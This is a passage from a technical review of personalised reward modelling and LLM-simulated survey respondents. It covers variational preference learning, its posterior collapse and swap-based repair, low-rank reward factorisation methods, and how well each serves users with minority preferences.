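None of these rows is the mean baseline, because the model with no personal information gives its own default answer, which may differ from the average person's. A rough calculation suggests that the twins would predict less accurately than the human average. If people's answers to a question have a variance of 1, predicting the human average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1. Predictions that correlate with the real answers at 0.20 can lower this to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 at best. But the twins' average answer was typically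 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average, which adds 0.35² ≈ 0.12 and brings the error to 1.08. Using the average answer of a dozen other people would give about the same error (1 + 1/12). Twins are still useful for questions that nobody has answered yet, since those have no human average to use.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They shrank towards the language model's default answer instead of the average person's. The twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose politics were not moderate. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best results overall from the older GPT-4.1.

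Giving a model only demographics works no better. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American social attitudes, the best models only tied with the table. On questions about values asked in 63 countries, all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their opinions. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The models' predictions are therefore likely to be especially bad for someone who disagrees with most people of the same party, age or religion. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest, although the study did not include the strongest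 models of late 2026.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, hid some answers in two surveys about automated and light electric vehicles and had three language models predict them from each person's remaining answers. The models were mostly more accurate than a simple rule that copies the person's answer to the most similarly worded question. Their accuracy fell as the share of known answers shrank, and in one survey it dropped to the level of the rule.

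Another approach is to train the language model on each person's answers in a way that borrows from matrix factorisation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, first adjust a model's weights using everyone's survey answers and then add a small correction for each user u. Leaving out scaling factors, a weight matrix becomes

W_u = W₀ + U(Σ + C_u)Vᵀ + α_u β_uᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix. U, Σ and V hold a limited number of directions learned from the whole population, and C_u changes how strongly this user's version relies on each direction and how it mixes them. The last term adds one direction specific to this user, for answers that the shared directions cannot express. C_u starts at zero, so a user with no data gets the population's model.

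Li and colleagues report that their method is at least as accurate as one that trains a much larger separate correction for every user. Both methods produce personal models, so the comparison doesn't show how much either improves on the average answer. Each user in their surveys gives only 20 to 40 answers, while C_u alone can contain 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix. Only the private direction could represent a value nobody else shares, and it has to be learned from those few answers.

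## An autoencoder that infers a user's reward function, and how it can ignore the user

A correction trained separately for each user needs more answers than most people give. The autoencoders for film ratings avoid this problem because all users share one encoder. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same design to a reward model. Its method, Variational Preference Learning, takes a handful of one person's comparisons and computes that person's reward function, a rule for scoring outputs. The model needs no extra training for a new user.

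### From a few comparisons to a personal reward

The method has four steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector.
2. The encoder combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected answers in each of the user's comparisons. It then merges the comparisons into a mean and a variance for every entry of a code z.
3. The system draws z from the bell curves with these means and variances, and attaches it to the vector of a new answer.
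4. The decoder, a small neural network, turns the result into a score r(answer, z).

The chance that the user prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores that depend on the user. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over users:

log P(the user's choices, given z) − β · D

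The first term measures how well the model predicts the choices. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the code's bell curves are from the standard one, with mean 0 and variance 1. An entry with mean m and variance v adds ½(m² + v − ln v − 1) to D. This amount is zero only when m is 0 and v is 1. Subtracting β · D shrinks everyone's code towards the standard curve, as in the variational autoencoder of Liang and colleagues. Training needs a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but nothing else about that person.

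Suppose z is a single number, and the decoder scores an answer as its general quality plus z times its length. People who like detail might get a z of +2, and people who like short answers might get −2. If z were always 0, the model would score answers by quality alone, and everyone would get the same reward function.

The code's uncertainty also helps the system choose its questions. Poddar and colleagues had it pick the comparisons whose answers should reveal most about z. In simulated robot tasks, this worked as well as asking about twice as many random questions. But the system chooses questions that separate the kinds of people it was trained on, so someone with an unfamiliar preference may never be asked a question that reveals it.

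### The first experiments, with simulated users

Poddar and colleagues found no large collection of realistic comparisons from people with diverse opinions, so they simulated users. For a small data set called Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Both types of simulated user ranked birds first and rabbits last, but they disagreed about whether dogs or cats came second. For a harder data set, UltraFeedback-P, the researchers used chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user always chose the answer that scored higher on one of these qualities. One version of the data set has two types of user, for helpfulness and honesty, and the other has four, one for each quality.

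The encoder saw one to four comparisons per user in Pets, eight in the two-type version of UltraFeedback-P, and two to eight in the four-type version. The table shows how many choices each model predicted correctly when GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, supplied the vectors.

| Test | One shared reward model | Variational Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 94.9% | 100% |
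| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Much of the 25-point gain with two types comes from the design of the test. The researchers removed every pair of answers on which the two types agreed, which left about 4,000 pairs. On each of these, a shared reward model that is right about one type is wrong about the other, so it cannot do better than 50% when both types label every pair. In Pets, the types agree on five of the six possible pairings, and the shared model was already right 95% of the time overall. Its score was much lower on the sixth, dogs against cats, where it beat guessing only because one type supplied more of the data.

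With four types the gain was 8 points. In a side experiment, Poddar and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the honesty type alone, and it reached 77%. If the other types are about as predictable, a model that knew every user's type would also score about 77%. Variational Preference Learning would then have closed roughly a third of the gap between the shared model and that figure.

In another experiment, more relevant to minorities, five simulated users ranked five places where a household robot could put a bowl, and most put the desk first. The shared reward model learned to favour the desk for everyone. Variational Preference Learning recovered all five users' rewards, including those of users who wanted the bowl elsewhere.

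The method also tolerated mistakes in users' answers. When the researchers reversed a quarter of each user's answers at test time, it still predicted better than the shared model. With half reversed, the answers contained no information about the user, and the method's accuracy fell to the shared model's level.

### How the code comes to be ignored

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) repeated the language experiments with two newer models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. With four types of user, the code contained no information about the user. This failure, in which the model ignores the code and treats everyone alike, is called posterior collapse, because the encoder's distribution for z is known as the posterior. Researchers had known about it for years in other variational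 autoencoders, but Kim and Kim believe they are the first to report it in preference learning.

An entry of the code counted as active if its mean varied by more than a small threshold between users. With four types, none of the 1,024 entries was active with either language model, at any of three values of β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. The method was about 57% accurate, the same as one shared reward model.

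Kim and Kim suggest two causes. First, the encoder must compress a few noisy choices between long texts on unrelated subjects into one vector, z, which is difficult. Someone who likes detail, for example, may still choose the shorter of two answers because the longer one contains a mistake. Early in training, z is therefore unreliable, and the decoder predicts better if it gives z little weight. Second, the decoder can do fairly well without z, because it receives the whole prompt and answer and can learn what most people like.

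Once the decoder ignores z, the encoder cannot improve the predictions, so it no longer learns from training which differences between users matter. Only D still affects the code, pulling every mean to 0 and every variance to 1. Once they reach those values, D is zero, and a small change to either the encoder or the decoder alone brings no benefit. Kim and Kim found that the encoder's output contained some signal at first but soon drifted to the standard bell curve, after which replacing a user's code with random noise made almost no difference to the predictions.

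A rough calculation suggests that β was not too high. In the length example, codes of +2 and −2 with a variance of ¼ each add 2.3 to D. If all 1,024 entries were that informative, the total penalty at a β of 0.000003 would be about 0.007 per comparison. Raising accuracy from 57% to 62% improves the first term of the objective by about 0.019 per comparison, if the model is equally confident in all its predictions. A useful code would have improved the objective overall, so training must have failed to find one. Lowering β did not reliably help. With two types of user, the code was completely inactive at the lowest β and mostly active at the middle one.

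These results do not directly contradict the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues reported for four types. They list β as zero in their settings for UltraFeedback-P, and they used older language models. The data also seem to differ, since a shared reward model scored 62% on Kim and Kim's two-type data but 50% in the original experiments. The newer data must therefore include many choices that a shared reward can predict, which probably makes it easier for training to settle on a model that ignores z.

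### The swap test

To find out what a working code looks like, Kim and Kim created an opposite for every user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in each of the user's comparisons, then gave the swapped comparisons to the encoder. The user and the opposite disagree on every comparison, so an encoder that has learned anything about people's preferences should give them different codes.

They ran this test on Pets throughout training. With the larger language model, the code collapsed, and the means and variances for each user and their opposite became nearly identical. With the smaller one, the two sets of means moved apart until one was close to the negative of the other, while the variances stayed the same. In the length example, reversing the choices of a user with a z of +2 would give −2, with the same uncertainty. The smaller model predicted 99.7% of choices correctly and the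 larger one 75.3%. This fits the idea that a decoder with richer information about the answers needs z less, but it is only one comparison.

The test doesn't require knowing anyone's true type, so developers could run it on comparisons from real people. It can reveal a complete loss of individual differences, but it isn't designed to find a partial one. Suppose a code records only whether a user likes long answers. It would change sign for most users under the swap, so the result would look good even if the code had lost a value that only a few people hold.

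### A repair based on the same reversal

Kim and Kim's repair, Swap-guided Preference Learning, trains the encoder to produce the mirror image that they saw in the working code. It adds a small multiple of this term to the quantity that training minimises:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

μ and ℓ are a user's means and log-variances, and μ′ and ℓ′ are those of the user's opposite. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The whole term is zero if the means reverse and the variances stay the same. An encoder that gives both people the same non-zero means receives the full penalty of 1 in the first part. The weight η, normally 0.1, makes the means count for more than the variances.

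The repair also gives the code a more flexible distribution. A bell curve has only one peak, so it poorly fits a population with several distinct types. Kim and Kim therefore pass z through two further transformations, each of which shifts and stretches it. To control them, the encoder produces an extra vector c, which is combined with the opposite user's vector c′. The shift depends on ½(c − c′), which changes sign when the choices are reversed, and the stretch depends on ½(c + c′), which stays the same. This separation helps the final code keep the mirror-image property.

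The last change is in the decoder, which now uses z to rescale and shift the entries of the answer's vector instead of attaching z to the vector. This is so that a clear code can have a large effect on the score and an uncertain one a small effect.

The next table compares the methods at a β of 0.000003. The percentages in brackets are the shares of active entries in the code.

| Data and language model | One shared reward model | Variational Preference Learning | Swap-guided Preference Learning |
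|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3 billion parameters | 62.3% | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) |
| Two types, 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) |
| Four types, 3 billion | 57.1% | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| Four types, 8 billion | 57.4% | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |

With two types, about 90% of the entries in the original method's code were active, yet the code was no more useful than having none. A code can vary from user to user without helping to predict their choices, so a developer who checked only for active entries would have missed the problem. Comparing accuracy with that of a shared reward model, the equivalent of the mean baseline here, reveals it.

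When Kim and Kim removed parts of the repair, they found that the flexible code mattered most. With the larger language model and four types, it raised accuracy to 59.1% by itself and to 62.1% with either of the other two changes. The mirror-image penalty alone had no effect in that setting. But with the smaller model, leaving out the penalty lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. The new decoder was most useful with noisy data. After the researchers reversed a quarter of all choices, the full repair still scored 61.4%, but without the new decoder it scored 58.1%.

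The gain was much smaller when each user gave only two to four comparisons. The repair scored 58.1%, while the shared model and the original method both scored 56.9%. Nearly a third of the original method's code was active in this test, again without any benefit. So the repair prevents collapse with very few comparisons, but it still learns little about each person. Kim and Kim acknowledge that even collecting separate comparisons can burden users, and they hope to infer preferences from ordinary conversation instead.

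### What these tests can say about real people

These users are all artificial, and their choices come from GPT-4's scores. Users of the same type all follow the same rule, so nobody has values that differ from the rest of their type, and a code that identified one of the four types would capture all of a user's preferences. Kim and Kim also report accuracy only for all types together, so it is unclear whether some types gain more than others. Collapse removes everyone's individual differences equally. It should do the most harm to people who most often disagree with the shared reward, as in the bowl example, but these experiments did not measure that.

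The original method has done poorly on comparisons from real people. Xu and colleagues found that it predicted about 57% of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, while a shared reward model predicted 63–65%. On Chatbot Arena, the original method predicted 62–65% of choices and the shared model 78–80%. The comparison was uneven, because the original method used GPT-2 while the shared model used vectors from a much stronger language model.

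In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested the method with Llama models instead. They used data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes many controversial subjects. They kept only comparisons on which several automatic judges disagreed, since those are more likely to depend on taste. The median user had supplied 22 comparisons in PRISM and seven in Chatbot Arena. The method was right about 58% of the time on PRISM and 55–57% on Chatbot Arena. The same language models, asked to pick the better answer without any training or information about the user, scored 52–53% on PRISM and 54% on Chatbot Arena. Part of the method's small lead may come from training on everyone's choices, which a shared reward model would also get.

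Simulated robots provide a test with clearer differences between users. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, compared the method with a shared reward model on six control tasks in which each user cares about a different goal. It was 0.4 points better on one task and 1 to 4 points worse on the other five. Their own method had the same information about who made each comparison and scored 12 to 50 points higher than the shared model, so the data did contain usable differences. (They too report posterior collapse, but they mean training runs in which the encoder produced invalid numbers, which is a different fault.)

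Kalra and colleagues also tested how well Variational Preference Learning predicts the choices of a person unlike anyone in its training data. In a task with four users who each wanted a robot arm to reach a different point, they trained the model on three users and then gave it 30 comparisons from the fourth. It correctly predicted 36%, 33%, 0% or 100% of the fourth user's other choices, depending on who was left out. A score of 0% is far worse than guessing, and suggests that the encoder gave that user a code for someone with opposite wishes. Kalra and colleagues' own method, which describes each person as a weighted mixture of directions found in everyone's choices, scored 100% for all four. An encoder trained on familiar types of user can therefore be confidently wrong about a new type, even with plenty of feedback.

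### When the data stay on people's devices

Feedback about values can be private, and a company may prefer not to collect it in one place. In federated learning, each device, or client, trains on its own data and sends a server only the changes to the model. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* that federated learning makes posterior collapse more likely. A client has few comparisons, so a good code improves the first term of the objective only a little, and the divergence D can outweigh that improvement. Each client's data also contains only its own user's kind of preference, so it doesn't show how that user differs from others.

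The test used comparisons from a public data set about helpful and harmless answers. Half of the clients had only helpfulness comparisons, and the other half had only harmlessness comparisons. With the original method, the two groups' codes overlapped throughout training.

Their fix replaces the standard bell curve that each client's code shrinks towards with a weighted mixture of other clients' codes, and each client learns to give more weight to the clients that resemble it. Another term in the loss pulls each client's code towards one of two learned points and keeps those points far apart. The server assigns each client to a point by sorting the clients into two clusters.

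Koo and colleagues then trained a chatbot on the resulting rewards and had a GPT-4o model compare its answers with those of the untrained chatbot. With 100 clients and Google's Gemma-2B model, the GPT-4o model rated the trained chatbot more helpful 60% of the time when the rewards came from the repaired method, 53% for the original method and 41–43% for two methods that learn a shared reward. It rated the trained chatbot more harmless 92%, 80% and 75–76% of the time, respectively. It is unclear why the original method beat the shared-reward methods even though its codes looked collapsed. In the published formula, the code raises or lowers the scores of "first answer" and "second answer" regardless of what the answers contain. Such a code seems unable to express a preference for harmless answers, so some of the advantage may come from other parts of the system.

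This study did vary the size of the groups. With ten clients and a smaller language model, the researchers put 80% of the clients in one group and 20% in the other, then reversed the shares. FedBiscuit is one of the two methods that learn a shared reward.

| Preferred by the judge for | Method | When 80% of clients want it | When 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | FedBiscuit | 51% | 44% |
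| Helpfulness | Repaired method | 68% | 65% |
| Harmlessness | FedBiscuit | 78% | 70% |
| Harmlessness | Repaired method | 90% | 87% |

Being in the minority lowered a group's score by 7 to 8 points under the shared reward and by about 3 under the repaired method. This is encouraging, but each evaluation used at most 30 answers, so 3 points is about one answer. The minority also consisted of two clients with identical aims, and the researchers had told the system in advance that there were two kinds of preference. The system would still assign a client with a third kind to one of the two clusters, and training would then pull that client's code towards a point representing other people's values. The clustering method also favours clusters of equal size, so when only two clients in ten belong to the minority, it may group some of the majority with them.

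## Reward models that mix a few shared components

Variational Preference Learning relies on an encoder to turn a person's comparisons into a code, and the encoder can misread someone unlike its training users. Several newer methods do without the encoder. They write user u's reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

R_u(x, y) = w_u·φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) lists the answer's scores from a few components that the model learns from everyone's choices. The vector w_u holds the user's weight for each component. This is matrix factorisation again, with w_u as the user vector and φ(x, y) as the item vector. But here a neural network computes the item vector from the text, so the model can score an answer that nobody has judged before.

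Suppose a reward model has two components. Answer A scores 3 on the first and 1 on the second, while answer B scores 1 and 2. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a reward of 2.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so the Bradley–Terry model gives an 80% chance of choosing A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the rewards are 1.4 and 1.8, and the chance falls to 40%.

As in matrix factorisation, a new user is easy to add once training has fixed the components. Only one weight per component is unknown, so a handful of comparisons can give a rough estimate.

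### Training LoRe and adding a new user

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, built a simple version in four steps:

1. An existing reward model turns each prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, which stay fixed.
2. A matrix with one row per component turns this list into the component scores φ(x, y).
3. Training adjusts the matrix and all the training users' weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
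4. When a new user arrives, the matrix stays fixed, and the same procedure finds that user's weights.

The third step minimises

Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ log(1 + exp(−w_u·[φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)]))

where the inner sum covers user u's n_u comparisons. Dividing by n_u gives every user the same influence, so people who have made hundreds of comparisons do not dominate. A group with few members still has little influence.

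LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. It uses whichever number of components, between 2 and 50, best predicts held-out choices on average. As with film ratings, choosing the number this way can leave out a small group's taste. With five components, LoRe has only 20,480 shared parameters plus five for each user, while the version of Variational Preference Learning in the same tests had about 2.4 million.

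### Three related designs

PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), lets weights be negative and shrinks them towards zero with a penalty on their squares. When it learns the weights and components together, the result can depend heavily on random starting values, so PReF starts from a singular value decomposition of the table of recorded choices. The decomposition needs several people to compare the same pairs of answers, which few real data sets provide.

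Shenfeld and colleagues also note that the components are not unique. Someone could mix them together and adjust everyone's weights to compensate without changing any prediction. A single weight therefore does not reveal what a person values, even if the predictions are good.

PReF also chooses its questions. It tracks how much the user's answers have revealed about each direction of taste, then generates two responses for the user to compare that differ mainly along the least certain direction. Fifteen such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. As with Variational Preference Learning, though, the questions cannot uncover a value that the model does not already represent.

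The method of Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, gives each user an ideal point, in effect an imaginary perfect answer, and scores real answers by how close they come to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes, with non-negative weights that add up to one. This looks different from the common form, but the two are closely related. If f(A) and f(B) are the positions of two answers and a is the user's ideal point, the difference in reward is

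‖f(B)‖² − ‖f(A)‖² + 2[f(A) − f(B)]·a

The first two terms are the same for everyone, and the last is an inner product with a user vector. PAL therefore adds one component, the squared length of f, whose weight is the same for all users. With that component, PAL can represent someone who likes medium-length answers best, whereas a plain score for length could only represent a preference for longer or shorter ones. A second version of PAL uses an inner product directly, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's form.

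In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind independently proposed the same form of reward model as LoRe and PReF. The DeepMind team allows negative weights and trains a whole language model to produce the components, instead of adding a matrix to a frozen one.

They also tested whether learning the components requires data on who made each comparison. They trained an ordinary shared reward model, then refitted its last layer to each new user's choices. The refitted models did no better than the shared one. They conclude that a model trained without telling users apart fails to learn the features on which users differ. But the refitting may have failed partly because ten examples are far too few to set the weights of a language model's last layer, which usually has thousands of inputs.

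### Results with simulated users

Each method works well on simulated users that its designers created. To test LoRe, Bose and colleagues used PersonalLLM, a data set in which ten existing reward models score answers from eight chatbots. Each of 1,000 new users was a random blend of those models and supplied nine comparisons. LoRe then predicted 93% of choices in the most diverse population and 96% in the least diverse one, compared with 86% and 93% for a single reward model shared by all users. These users suit LoRe well because their weights, like LoRe's, are non-negative and add up to one. The comparisons were also easy, because each one paired a user's favourite of the eight answers with their least favourite.

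PReF's simulated users were language models playing people with one of 84 combinations of two traits, such as a liking for concise or formal answers. After 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, Variational Preference Learning scored 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%. The paper describes these scores both as accuracy at ranking pairs and as the share of generated answers that beat the default. Guessing gives 50% on either measure. With fewer than ten answers, PReF ranked pairs 10–15% more accurately than a shared reward model. Unlike Variational Preference Learning, it kept improving after ten answers, probably because it refits the weights to every new answer, while Variational Preference Learning's encoder stays fixed.

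PAL did much better on its own test, which used summaries of Reddit posts. One group of simulated users always preferred the longer summary, and a smaller group always preferred the shorter one. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 92% of choices, compared with 55% for a language model trained on everyone's choices together. But the test only required identifying which of two groups each user belonged to.

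Barreto and colleagues set a harder task. They defined 13 simple features of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each feature. This allows 8,192 kinds of user, most of whom never appeared in training. After ten comparisons, their method predicted about 70% of a new user's choices, more than a shared model did. If users are as likely to like each feature as to dislike it, every kind of user has an equally common opposite, so no shared model can beat 50%. Given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance.

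In another test, they treated eight or ten existing reward models as the users and held out one at a time. With 50 comparisons from the held-out model, their method matched or beat a shared reward model in most cases. These "users" are closer to real people because they learned from human choices, but each one averages the preferences of many people. The researchers also had to remove every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority, because otherwise the models agreed too much for the test to work.

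### Results with real people

Many tests with real people use PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. Bose and colleagues describe it as containing 8,011 live conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The participants gave feedback on the models' answers and stated what they wanted from a chatbot in general.

PRISM's participants did not judge the same prompts, so PReF could not use the data as is. Shenfeld's team used language models to simulate participants' judgments until each prompt had 50, so PReF's results on this data set depend partly on simulated judgments. LoRe does not require people to judge the same prompts. Bose and colleagues kept the users with at least six conversations and split them into 643 for training and 643 held out as new users. The new users supplied an average of 3.87 comparisons each.

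Their second data set, Reddit TLDR, comes from 40 paid workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts. Half of the workers were used for training, and each new worker supplied 50 comparisons.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested the same methods and their own, Meta Reward Modeling, on the same two data sets. The table shows accuracy for new users. The Reddit rows differ in how many comparisons each training worker supplied.

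| Data | Tested by | Shared reward model | LoRe | PAL | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | 59.0% | – |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| Reddit, 100 each | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 66.2% | 64.9% | – |
| Reddit, 100 each | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 68.6% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, 150 each | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | 63.8% | – |
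| Reddit, 150 each | Cai and colleagues | 68.2% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 69.5% |

LoRe beat the shared model by ten points on PRISM in the first test but lost by one point in the second. On Reddit, LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 0.8 with 100 comparisons per training worker, mainly because the shared model did much better the second time. As in the early comparisons of autoencoders and matrix factorisation, a weak baseline made LoRe look better than it was.

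LoRe's own accuracy on PRISM fell by eight points, so a weak baseline cannot explain the whole difference. PAL's accuracy for PRISM's training users also fell, from 71% in the first test to 62% in the second, so the two teams probably prepared the data or trained the models differently. Until someone finds the cause, the ten-point gain is weak evidence that four comparisons can reveal much about a person.

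(The figures for Meta Reward Modeling are from the version that used the same frozen reward model as most of the other methods. With a newer one it reached 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6–69.8% on Reddit.)

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices, using components learned from simulated users. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version tailored to them. They preferred the tailored version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Testing generated answers is closer to how a real system would use the weights than testing predictions alone. But the experiment did not include answers tailored to the average person, so some of the 67% may come from changes that almost everyone would have liked.

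PAL's test with real people used Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of choices between computer-generated images. PAL predicted 70.5% of the choices, and PickScore, an earlier shared model, predicted 68.0%. But PAL with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal point, also beat PickScore, so the improvement is not evidence of personalisation. Chen and colleagues point out that data sets like Pick-a-Pic and the Reddit one have strict rules for judging, which make people's choices more alike than their tastes. The Pick-a-Pic test included only people who were already in the training data.

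### The users whom the models serve worst

Meta Reward Modeling is designed to help people whose preferences are hard to learn. It uses only two components, and learns both the components and a shared set of starting weights, w₀. For each training user, it takes one small step from w₀ to better fit a tenth of the user's comparisons. It then tests the new weights on the other nine-tenths, and adjusts w₀ and the components so that the first step works better for the next user. New users also start at w₀, and a few small steps leave everyone fairly close to it, so this is another form of shrinkage.

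Training also gives more weight to users whose choices the model predicts badly after this step. If a user's loss is L and the median loss is τ, the user's weight is σ((L − τ)/0.5). A loss one unit above the median gets a weight of 0.88, and a loss one unit below gets 0.12.

Cai and colleagues report accuracy for the worst-served 10%, 20% and 50% of users as well as the average. The first three rows below are their results for new users in PRISM. The last row is a calculation of what chance alone would produce if the model were 65% accurate for every user and were tested on ten comparisons per user.

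| | All users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| Without extra weight for hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
| Without the learned starting point | 63.1% | 36.1% | 41.9% | 51.4% |
| Luck alone | 65% | 37% | 44% | 53% |

The extra weight for hard users added 0.7 points for the worst-served tenth of users and 0.4 points overall. The learned starting point helped more, but it helped the worst-served users about as much as everyone else. In further tests, concentrating on the hardest 10% of users lowered average accuracy without helping the worst-served users.

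The last row shows a problem with the measure. Users in PRISM had about six conversations each, and half of these were used for testing, so each user's accuracy could easily be based on only about ten comparisons. If so, the model may have been about equally accurate for everyone, and the "worst-served" users may just have been unlucky. Testing the same people on a second set of comparisons would show whether the same users came out worst. Without such a check, training may also be giving extra weight to people who answered erratically.

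On PRISM, accuracy improved slightly when the number of components rose from one to two, then stayed about the same. On the partly simulated version of PRISM, PReF's accuracy kept rising until about six components. Real people may differ in fewer ways than the simulated ones, or the real data may be too sparse to reveal more than one or two differences.

### What non-negative weights leave out

LoRe's weights are non-negative and add up to one, so its prediction for any user lies between the lowest and highest predictions of its components. In the first example, A beats B by 2 points on the first component and loses by 1 on the second, so the predicted chance of choosing A is between 27% and 88%, whatever the user's weights are. If every component favours A, LoRe predicts that every user will favour A.

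Suppose nearly all training users like detailed answers, though some like them more than others. LoRe might then learn one component that gives 2 points for each extra unit of detail and another that gives 0.5. A new user dislikes detail and would give it −1 point per unit, so when one of two answers is a unit more detailed, this user chooses it 27% of the time. As the user makes more comparisons, LoRe moves all the weight to the second component, which still rewards detail. It then predicts that the user will choose the more detailed answer 62% of the time, and further comparisons cannot lower that prediction. PReF, reward features and Meta Reward Modeling do not have this problem, because they can give a component a negative weight.

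LoRe could represent this person if one of its components rewarded brevity. In general, a model with LoRe's weights needs at most J + 1 components to match a model with J components and negative weights, as long as users' tastes stay within some fixed distance of the average. For J = 2, the three components are like the corners of a triangle drawn around the whole population. But training puts the corners where they best fit the training users, and a few people with an unusual taste may remain outside the triangle. PAL has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not generalise to new users outside the region its prototypes enclose, and suggest adding prototypes over time.

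Components that are too alike make this region even smaller. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined reward models whose component weights depend on the prompt. In ordinary training, the components became strongly correlated and the model weighted them almost equally for every prompt. Adding penalties for similar components and for evenly spread weights removed most of the overlap. With 50 examples of a new preference, accuracy on the personalisation benchmark RPR then rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 without the penalties. In a separate test, the penalties lowered accuracy on everyone's choices by two to three points.

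### Values that no component represents

Allowing negative weights does not help if no component responds to what a person values, as with item E in the first worked example. Suppose a user wants recipes without animal products, and two recipes have the same component scores although only one contains animal products. The model then gives each recipe a 50% chance of being preferred, however many such questions the user has answered.

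The model may also infer the wrong value. If the vegan recipes the user chose happened to be shorter, the user's weights would move towards a component for brevity. The model would then favour short answers on every subject, which the user never asked for.

In LoRe, a value can be lost before training begins, because the matrix can only recombine the 4,096 numbers from a frozen reward model trained on many people's pooled choices. If those numbers do not distinguish vegan recipes from others, no matrix can recover the distinction.

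### Which populations can teach the components

A model can learn a component only if some users' choices depend on it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) states this as a theorem about the common form R_u = w_u·φ. In each round, a random user asks something, sees a few answers and picks one. The system then refits its components and weights. Its regret is the user's reward for the best available answer minus their reward for the answer the system ranks first.

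The theorem depends on the matrix

G = average over users of w_u w_uᵀ

If the system's component scores for an answer are wrong by a vector v, user u's reward for that answer changes by w_u·v. The average squared change over all users is vᵀGv. If this average is zero, the error doesn't affect anyone's choices, so the data cannot reveal it.

Kang calls the population diverse enough if users' weights span every direction in which an error could change the answer the system ranks first. A simple method that always acts on its current best estimate then keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. If the population is not diverse enough, no method in a broad class can keep regret below a limit. In the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, which doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. A sufficient condition for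 fast learning is that vᵀGv is above zero for every non-zero v.

These results make two strong assumptions: the users are a fixed, finite group, and each user's best answer always beats the others by at least some minimum margin. Together with the technical conditions, the margin seems to rule out the slow case. Two models that predict almost the same choices must give every answer almost the same reward, so if the best answer leads by a fixed margin, both models will rank it first. Slow learning probably requires users whose top answers are nearly tied, which is common in practice. Kang's simulations show only the fast case. They used ten users whose weights were diverse enough, and regret soon stopped growing.

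The theorem does not mention rare values, but it is possible to infer something about them from G. Suppose a share ε of users put a weight of a on a direction v of length one, and everyone else puts no weight on it. Then

vᵀGv = εa²

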